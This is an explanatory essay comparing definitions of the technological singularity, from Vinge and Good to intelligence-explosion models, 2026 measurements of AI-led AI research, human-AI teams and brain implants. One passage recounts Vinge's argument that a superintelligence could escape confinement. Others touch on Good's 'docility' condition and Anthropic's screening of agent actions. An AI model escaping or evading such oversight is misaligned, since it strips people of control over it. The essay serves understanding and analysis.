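# Competing definitions of the technological singularity: smarter humans, self-replicating machines, uploaded minds, and Kevin Kelly's "always near"

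## Where the word came from and how its meanings multiplied

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition, driven by technology, after which human affairs could not go on as before. People who use the phrase today mostly mean artificial intelligence that improves itself, with each improvement making the next one easier, until humans can no longer keep up. The phrase is older than that usage, and writers have also applied it to humans made smarter by technology, factories that build copies of themselves, human minds running on fast computers, and a change of era that people notice only after it has happened. When Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, nobody could check the claim without first settling which meaning he had in mind.

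### Two borrowed images

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well behaved, for example because it has no value or no slope there. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, explains it with y = 1/x. When x is 0.1, y is 10; when x is 0.001, y is 1,000. As x shrinks towards zero, y grows without limit, and at zero the function has no value. Singularities usually involve infinity, but not always. The graph of the absolute value of x is a V that stays finite but has no slope at its corner, and mathematicians can call that point a singularity too.

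Physicists took over the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of gravity give an infinite density. Around that centre is the event horizon, a surface from inside which nothing can escape, not even light. The known laws fail at the centre, so it serves as a metaphor for rules breaking down. Forces are still finite at the horizon, but an outside observer can't see past it, so it serves as a metaphor for ignorance. A good deal of later confusion comes from authors who switched between the two metaphors.

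### Von Neumann, as Ulam remembered him

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is in a single sentence of a 49-page obituary. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam did not mention thinking machines or superior minds. In the previous sentence, von Neumann worries that a future civilisation might stop valuing abstract science, so the conversation seems to have been about how far human concerns could shift.

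"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. Near such a point, a function takes practically every possible value, however close one gets, rather than tending to infinity. Ulam may not have meant the term so exactly, but a page later he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting politics from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematician's method for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. That method fails at singularities. If Ulam intended the connection, his remark is about a point past which even von Neumann could not extrapolate.

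Later readers have read too much into Ulam's sentence. Kurzweil, for example, takes Ulam to be saying that progress is exponential, but Ulam wrote only that it was accelerating.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* traces the idea to the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, whose version had nothing to do with speed. Maxwell wrote of "singular points" in nature and in human affairs, such as a rock balanced on a mountainside or a small word that starts a war. At such a point, a tiny push determines the outcome, such as which of two valleys the rock falls into, and prediction becomes impossible.

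### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the word its lasting meaning. He first used it on a panel in 1982 and then in a 900-word opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes the key passage. Vinge wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point that humans could no more see into than the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. As evidence, he said that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to a distant future. Anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress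 enough to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later he made the full case. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He saw four ways it could happen:

1. Computers "awake" and become superhumanly intelligent.
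2. Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity.
3. Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

The first three depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his date on its steady improvement over the preceding decades. That trend gives no date for the biological option. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such thirty-year promises for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

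Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly revised version of the NASA paper, came out that winter in *Whole Earth Review*. In both versions, Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence and then distanced himself from it, saying that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhumanity was "the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In a world without a singularity, he wrote, hardware would improve for a while and then level off, because nobody could automate the design work needed for the next generation. People would own very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up. They would probably think it a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. By Vinge's definition, no amount of wealth or technology counts as a singularity unless superhuman minds arrive as well.

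Vinge distinguished two grades of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-level mind that only runs faster. He used it to argue that nobody could keep a superintelligence locked up. A person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would have nearly two years to think for every minute of theirs, and Vinge had little doubt that the person would get out. Strong superhumanity is a mind of a higher kind than ours. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, so he illustrated the difference with a dog: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" In the NASA version, he added that a dog's mind might be different if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up, so the distinction he cared about is between structure and speed. He thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to what follows a singularity,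 but he called both kinds superhuman, which leaves it unclear whether a world of merely fast minds would satisfy his own definition.

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) gave three meanings of "singularity". The first, from mathematics, is a place where some regularity is lost, such as the corner of a V, but "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". This answers the obvious objection that nothing in the real world becomes infinite. The second, from physics, is a place where the rules change profoundly and whatever lies beyond is harder to know. The third, a joke at his own expense, is "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism".

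Kurzweil published his book the same year, with a different emphasis. He defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He pictures it as a curve that has become almost vertical. He says explicitly that growth rates stay finite throughout and that the break in history exists only from the viewpoint of people who have not merged with their machines.

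Kurzweil's technological singularity is not an instance of the mathematical one he uses to explain the word, because the two involve different kinds of growth. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes ten years, an exponential quantity needs another ten years for every later doubling. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, the waits are 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on. These never add up to more than 20, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 20 years. This second curve is Kurzweil's 1/x example, with x as the years left before the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The growth he forecasts is exponential, with a rate that itself rises over time, and it never reaches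 such a date.

### Attempts to sort the meanings

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, because he found conversations about it too unfocused to test anything. They included the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the writer Kevin Kelly, and I. J. Good, the statistician who in 1965 had described an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines. Thirteen people commented, and Vinge replied.

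In his comment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the concept into three claims. Verticality means that technological development becomes extremely fast, superintelligence means that minds far beyond the human level come into existence, and unpredictability means that nobody can know beforehand what follows. Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was not clear which belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third did not, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had been mistaken about its nature. Bostrom granted that this was a purely verbal question, but he wanted it settled so that people would stop talking past one another. He thought it a mistake to build unpredictability into the definition.

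It was still unsettled nine years later, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, complained on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007) that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

- **Accelerating Change** (Kurzweil). Core: technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Strong: change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely.
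- **Event Horizon** (Vinge). Core: minds better than ours will produce a future that differs in kind from the present. Strong: predicting a smarter mind requires being as smart as it is, so that future is absolutely unpredictable.
- **Intelligence Explosion** (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). Core: minds that technology has improved can improve the technology again. Strong: each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence surges far past the human level before physical limits stop it.

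The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, because it predicts what such minds will do, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, which holds that progress would outpace the old curve. Those two claims also contradict each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. The claim that "intelligence will surge to its physical limits" is a forecast about a world that the Event Horizon school considers impossible to forecast.

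The scheme is a good one, though its treatment of Vinge is debatable. Yudkowsky credits him with the original meaning and identifies it as Event Horizon. The *Omni* piece, with its impenetrable black hole, supports that. The 1993 essay fits less well, because there the greater minds are the essence and the runaway they set off gets at least as much attention as the fog beyond it. Nikola Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, puts Vinge equally in both schools. (Danaylov's seventeenth definition is a blank for the reader to fill in, and several of his other sixteen authors, Good among them, never used the word.)

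By 2010 Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature.

| | Meaning | What it amounts to | Proponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| B | Self-improving technology | Better tools speed up the making of better tools | Gary Flake |
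| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than humans come to exist | Singularity Institute |
| E | Prediction horizon | Present-day people cannot foresee what comes after | Vernor Vinge |
| F | Phase transition | A shift to a new form of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
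| G | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| H | Inflexion point | Growth along an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and begins to slow | Theodore Modis, the Extropian FAQ |
| I | Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | Few if any |

Some of these definitions are compatible, and Sandberg notes that Vinge's essay alone uses several. Others conflict. Under H, for example, the singularity is the moment when acceleration ends. Hardly anyone believes in the infinite progress described in the last row, yet Sandberg found that critics often assumed the word must mean that and dismissed every other version as unphysical. He also listed ways in which two people could agree on a definition and still differ. The change might happen to one small group or to the whole economy,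 and on the timescale of computers or of centuries.

Some critics wanted to drop the term altogether. Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, no longer use it much, according to AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI risk. The site also mentions the term's inconsistent history.

### Definitions and routes

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up what counts as a singularity with what technology would bring it about. Vinge kept these questions apart in his 2005 talk. He first named the essential change, creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans, and then listed possible paths to it. Events can settle arguments about the paths, because those are about engineering, but people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the definition.

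Smarter humans, self-copying machines and uploaded minds are all routes to a singularity. Intelligence amplification, Vinge's name for raising human ability with computers and networks, leads to greater-than-human minds, as his first route does, but without a separate machine mind. Vinge also lists networks that wake up without anyone having designed them to. Good's intelligence explosion is hard to classify because the feedback loop can be the way to a singularity or, as in Sandberg's definition C, the singularity itself. Uploading is a doubtful case because a human mind copied onto a fast computer is, at first, only weakly superhuman. Molecular factories fit Vinge's definition worst because they might transform material life without producing any new minds. Anyone who wants to call that a singularity needs a definition more like A, B or F.

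Kurzweil and Kelly disagree mainly about definitions. Kurzweil accepts several routes to the singularity at once and defines it by how steep the curve of technological progress is. Kelly replies that the singularity is always near, whatever the technology, because of how an exponential curve looks from any point on it.

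## The AI-centred version: machines that design better machines

Today, the singularity usually means AI that improves itself beyond human reach. The core of this idea goes back to I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people had a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought this could end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

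### Good's argument

Six years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that people still quote:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
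4. Those machines could do the same in turn. There would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 is fairly safe, because a designer far better than any human should be able to improve on the first ultraintelligent machine, the best that humans have designed, unless that machine is already close to some physical limit. Step 4 is weaker, because every generation has to find another worthwhile improvement, and the definition doesn't guarantee that it will. Step 1 is stronger than the argument requires. A machine that was bad at poetry and politics would be enough if it designed machines better than people can. The 1959 wording requires only a machine that is good enough at design,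 which is closer to what AI companies are now trying to build.

The docility condition applies only to step 5. The explosion would happen whether or not the machine was docile, but if it wasn't, people would still have to invent a way to control something cleverer than themselves. Good still thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but declined to guess how later ones would work, since machines would design them. He was right about the neural circuitry, at least for today's leading AI systems. His belief that designers would first need to understand more about the brain or human thought looks less accurate, because those systems came mostly from training on huge amounts of data.

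### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his 2010 article, the philosopher David Chalmers restates the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. He uses AI for human-level artificial intelligence, AI+ for anything above human level, and AI++ for a system as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse.

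1. Unless something prevents it, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again unless something prevents it.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, unless something prevents it.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His main argument for human-level AI is that a working brain could be copied in a computer. He also argues that engineers could repeat by artificial means what evolution did, but he gives this less weight because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. The step to AI+ assumes that people can extend whatever method produced AI at least a little further. The step to AI++ rests on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which is roughly that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate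 gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked that last step, arguing that if each generation's gain is half the size of the one before, the total gain can never exceed twice the first, however many generations follow. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out by requiring each generation to improve on the last by at least a fixed amount. This makes the step valid, but he accepts that critics can still doubt that each generation would improve that much. That depends on whether intelligence brings diminishing returns.

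Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and culture develops too, so humanity would eventually reach AI++ without any machines. Chalmers replied that the timing is what matters. At that rate, IQ scores would rise 90 points in 300 years, which might count as AI+ but is far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human. Other commentators feared that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers thought that engineers could build these in if intelligence needs them, and that the argument would then still hold.

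Chalmers uses "defeater" for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters can be situational (catastrophes and shortages of resources) or motivational (a lack of interest in building successors, or a decision not to build them). The argument can still be refuted, although its defenders could try to blame a defeater if no explosion came. Chalmers would be wrong if capable systems had the resources, tried to build something smarter and kept failing.

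Chalmers also defines the singularity by this loop, as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. A single superhuman machine that never built another would therefore meet Vinge's definition but not Chalmers's.

### A program that rewrites itself

Good's machine designs a different machine, which somebody then has to build, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky emphasised a machine that works on itself. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues retell Good's idea as machines becoming smart enough to make themselves smarter, and then spotting further improvements. A machine that improves its own program needs no new hardware, tools or people, because the program can edit its code, run the new version on the same computer and start again. In his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence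 Research Institute, Yudkowsky expected technological progress to move from the timescale of human neurons to that of transistors.

Current AI doesn't work quite like this. A large language model consists mostly of billions of numbers set by training, and neither its makers nor the model can improve it much by reading and editing them. But a model can help write the training code, run the experiments and prepare the data for its successor, which is closer to Good's picture than to Yudkowsky's. The successor then needs a new training run, and the experiments need a great many chips, so the loop makes heavy use of existing hardware even if it requires no new hardware.

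### Three loops and three explosions

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, divides Good's "design of machines" into three feedback loops. It measures all three by effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. The paper also quotes Good's argument, but stops just before the condition about docility.

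| Loop | What AI would take over | Main delay | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | About three months to train a leading model | About 10 trillion times |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to bring a new design into factories and make enough chips | A further million times |
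| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work, done by robots | Years to build a factory | A further 100,000 times, and more with solar power collected in space |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in that order. AI companies already hold the data on their own work, which happens entirely on computers. Chip designers pass much of their skill from master to apprentice, which leaves less data for AI to learn from, and they have to test ideas in the physical world. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

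The loops could produce three kinds of explosion. Software improvements alone might be enough for a software explosion. If they are not, better software and better chip designs together might drive an "AI-technology" explosion. Failing that, a "full-stack" explosion would add robots that build more chip factories. Critics of the intelligence explosion often focus on software, but a convincing case against a software explosion would not rule out the other two.

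Progress keeps accelerating if doubling the effort that goes into a loop more than doubles its output. For software, the central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research effort, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so the data don't settle whether progress would keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of continuing acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. These odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. A software-only explosion, which most resembles Yudkowsky's self-rewriting program, would arrive fastest but is the least likely to keep accelerating. The most likely to do so is an industrial expansion, which would arrive later because it has to wait for mines and factories.

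They use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than Yudkowsky, who means a chain reaction. They would be willing to use the term even if replacing human researchers with AI made progress much faster only once, and it then held steady at the new pace.

### How far the loop has closed

AI now does part of the work of developing better AI, and AI companies have begun to measure how much. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, reports that the company's Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL, gives the starting point as 1% in March. It also reports that AI collaborated with humans on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

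The method comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Anson Ho proposed splitting AI research into a list of tasks, much as the US government's O\*NET database does for ordinary occupations, and grading from 0 to 5 how far AI has automated each one. Anthropic's own Claude models supplied the ratings behind the 26%, and Claude took part in the work they rated. If the models overrate Claude's contribution, the figure is too high. A steady bias would not explain the steep rise, however, so the upward trend is easier to trust than the exact figure.

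Anthropic also gave some evidence on docility. About 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. According to KSL, Anthropic screens every action before it goes ahead and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion. That is over 20,000 blocked actions in a month, not including anything the screening missed.

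A large share of AI-led work need not mean faster progress. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main conclusion was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

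Outsiders can check only some of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimated how large an increase in research labour a doubling implies. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better software, and AI was speeding up only the software. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for software progress speeding up two to three times. That progress depends on researchers'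 labour and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights these equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Her figure, which she calls very uncertain, is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

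She warns that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's result does not show that they will compound. Davidson and colleagues expect an initial speed-up when AI first takes over research, whether or not the loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating afterwards. A doubling while people still direct the work is consistent with the acceleration either continuing or stopping.

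People still direct AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. For now, OpenAI's staff set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They could also decide to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI companies to coordinate on the pace of development, and an agreement to stop building more capable successors would be a motivational defeater in Chalmers's sense.

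Keeping people in the loop slows the process down. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that AI agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company, according to the technology news site The Decoder, which cites Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, the whole process can go at most ten times faster, however fast the machines are.

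The AI-centred version differs from the other versions in three ways: the thing that improves is a machine, it improves itself or builds its own successor, and humans need not take part. A feedback loop alone does not distinguish it, because human minds can also improve through an intelligence explosion. In Yudkowsky's 2007 example, people with brain-computer interfaces use their greater intelligence to design better interfaces.

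## Intelligence amplification: making humans smarter

In 1993 Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely "a much easier road" to superhumanity than AI alone, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. Someone working on IA adds to a mind that works, while an AI builder has to work out what people are and then build all of that into a machine. Vinge thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

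His comparison assumes that AI builders have to understand the mind before they can match it. The makers of today's leading systems mostly built them without that understanding, which removes much of the advantage he saw in IA. He also cited the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an add-on to a more primitive, crystal-based kind of life, but this precedent weakens his case because the add-on eventually replaced its host.

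Vinge listed research projects that looked ordinary but mattered more if intelligence amplification (IA) could lead to a singularity. Chess tournaments could admit teams of a human and a computer, which might help IA as much as admitting computers had helped AI. Decision-support software tended to just give users answers, and he wanted users to guide the program as well. Office networks could make a group more effective than its members if designers treated the group as a single organism. He saw the fastest progress on the internet, which connected millions of human minds to machines and which, in another of his routes to a singularity, might become intelligent without anyone designing it to. He also wanted direct links between brains and computers.

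### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The idea was almost forty years old by then. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had written about amplifying intelligence in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He argued that solving a problem comes down to selecting the right answer from the possible ones, and that intelligence tests largely measure how well people select. Since engineers can amplify the power to select, he reasoned, they should be able to amplify intellectual power, much as they already do physical power. As proof that this was possible, he pointed to the genome, which produces a brain better than any the genes could have specified in detail.

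In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would soon work together so closely that the partnership would think as no human brain ever had. But he also expected machines to outdo the brain at most things eventually. The partnership would fill the time in between, which he said might be 10 years or 500.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the idea into a research programme. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defines augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a person with tools, language, methods and training. His earlier report, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), illustrates this with a pencil he tied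 to a brick to "de-augment" the writer. The brick leaves the brain unchanged but makes writing, and any thinking that depends on it, slow and clumsy.

The report also has a section on whom to augment first. Engelbart chose computer programmers, because their work could feed back into the project:

1. Researchers build software that helps programmers work.
2. The programmers who are developing the next version use it themselves.
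3. They work faster and learn what the software lacks.
4. They build a better version, and the cycle starts again.

Engelbart called this a "regenerative feature" in the report, and later called the broader strategy "bootstrapping". He wanted skills, knowledge and procedures to develop together with the tools, and regarded the computer as only a supporting part. The mouse and the on-screen window came out of this work, though he described them as secondary products of the larger framework.

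Engelbart's loop is real, but it didn't produce an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky explained why in a 2008 post, *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. A mouse speeds up pointing at things, but it doesn't improve the brain that has the ideas. Thinking therefore takes up a growing share of the remaining time, and each round of better tools helps less. An explosion would require tools that improve the thinking itself or take it over.

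### Human and machine teams

The human-computer chess teams that Vinge had proposed were later tried. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played Veselin Topalov in an "advanced chess" match in which both players could consult a computer. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at directing their computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working together could matter more than a strong player or a strong machine.

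That advantage, and with it Licklider's interim, lasted perhaps fifteen years in chess. Chess programs became so strong that a human partner now seldom finds a better move than the machine's and can easily pick a worse one. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow computers, nearly all top-level games end in draws.

Other tasks show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. This made it possible to separate augmentation, where the team beats the human alone, from synergy, where the team beats both the human alone and the AI alone. If a team achieves augmentation without synergy, anyone who cares only about the result would do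 better to use the AI alone.

Hedges' g divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. On that scale, human-AI teams beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of the better partner working alone. The second result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Teams beat the better partner by 0.46 when it was the human, but fell 0.54 short when it was the AI.

One research group had run the same set-up on several tasks, which makes the contrast easy to see.

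| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The bird-spotters overruled it in the right places, unlike the people who could barely tell a fake review from a real one. This hypothesis would also explain the chess story.

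The type of task also mattered. Teams showed performance losses when they had to choose from a fixed set of options, and seemed to gain a little when they had to create something, though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Much of the poor performance may come from how experimenters arranged the work. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and the human made the final decision, which is close to the oracular arrangement Vinge had complained about. Only three experiments assigned each partner separate parts of the job in advance, and their average result was positive, but that is too few to support a conclusion.

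The 2024 analysis covered mostly older AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies. By late October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams again beat humans alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better partner, this time by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. The shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it isn't good evidence that teams are getting worse. Teams that divided the work did better on both measures, although it isn't clear whether the division was the cause.

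These averages may miss the cases that matter most for a singularity. The 2024 analysis excluded any task that a human or an AI could not do alone, but the most impressive amplification would be a team doing something that neither partner could do alone. Averages also don't explain where synergy comes from, as *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) points out. Repetition is one possible obstacle. According to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release on MIT research, even a very capable assistant won't help people who don't realise that it is repeating what they already know. This misunderstanding can even make their decisions worse, perhaps because they mistake the repetition for a second opinion.

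Amplification would compound only if the human partner improved as well as the machine. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 participants. Some worked on problems such as arithmetic or reading comprehension with an AI for about ten minutes and then lost access to it. Afterwards they did worse than people who had never had it, and they gave up more often. These results don't suggest that people improve by working with AI, but ten minutes of use is weak evidence about the effects of years of it, and an AI designed to teach might have the opposite effect.

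Human-computer teams do create a feedback loop, but through their tools. Programmers use AI to build better AI, which is Engelbart's loop with a much stronger tool. As AI does more of the thinking, this becomes the AI-centred version of the singularity, though people might still set the AI's aims. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, paraphrased the science-fiction writer David Brin's picture of computers as a "neo-neocortex", an extra outer layer of brain that supplies processing power while the organic part supplies desires and goals. Such a team could be superhuman even if its human member could no longer improve on the computer's chess moves.

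### Brain interfaces

A brain–computer interface either reads the activity of nerve cells and turns it into words or commands, or stimulates the cells to send information in. Vinge wrote that even a link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick from menus. He estimated that a link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely, and scientists would first have to understand the fine structure of vision.

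The most thorough record of what an implant can do comes from one man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he intends, and a language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced nearly two million words and kept a full-time job. In everyday use, he rated 53% of his sentences as exactly right without correction and another 26% as mostly right.

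In October 2026 Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, announced a faster result from one participant's first week of use. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says the company had not explained what the test involved. In *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, 江流川 (2026) compared the result with the university trials and considered the long record of home use at least as informative.

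| Trial | Words per minute | Word errors | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000-word vocabulary |
| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | About 25% | 1,024-word vocabulary |
| University of California, Davis, 2026 | 50 | 3.5% | Silent speech, sentences shown on a screen |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000-word vocabulary, first week |

The implants' speed has hardly risen since 2023, but errors have dropped sharply. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives 36 words per minute for typing on a phone and 160 for conversation. The implants restore much of a lost ability, but a healthy speaker is still about twice as fast.

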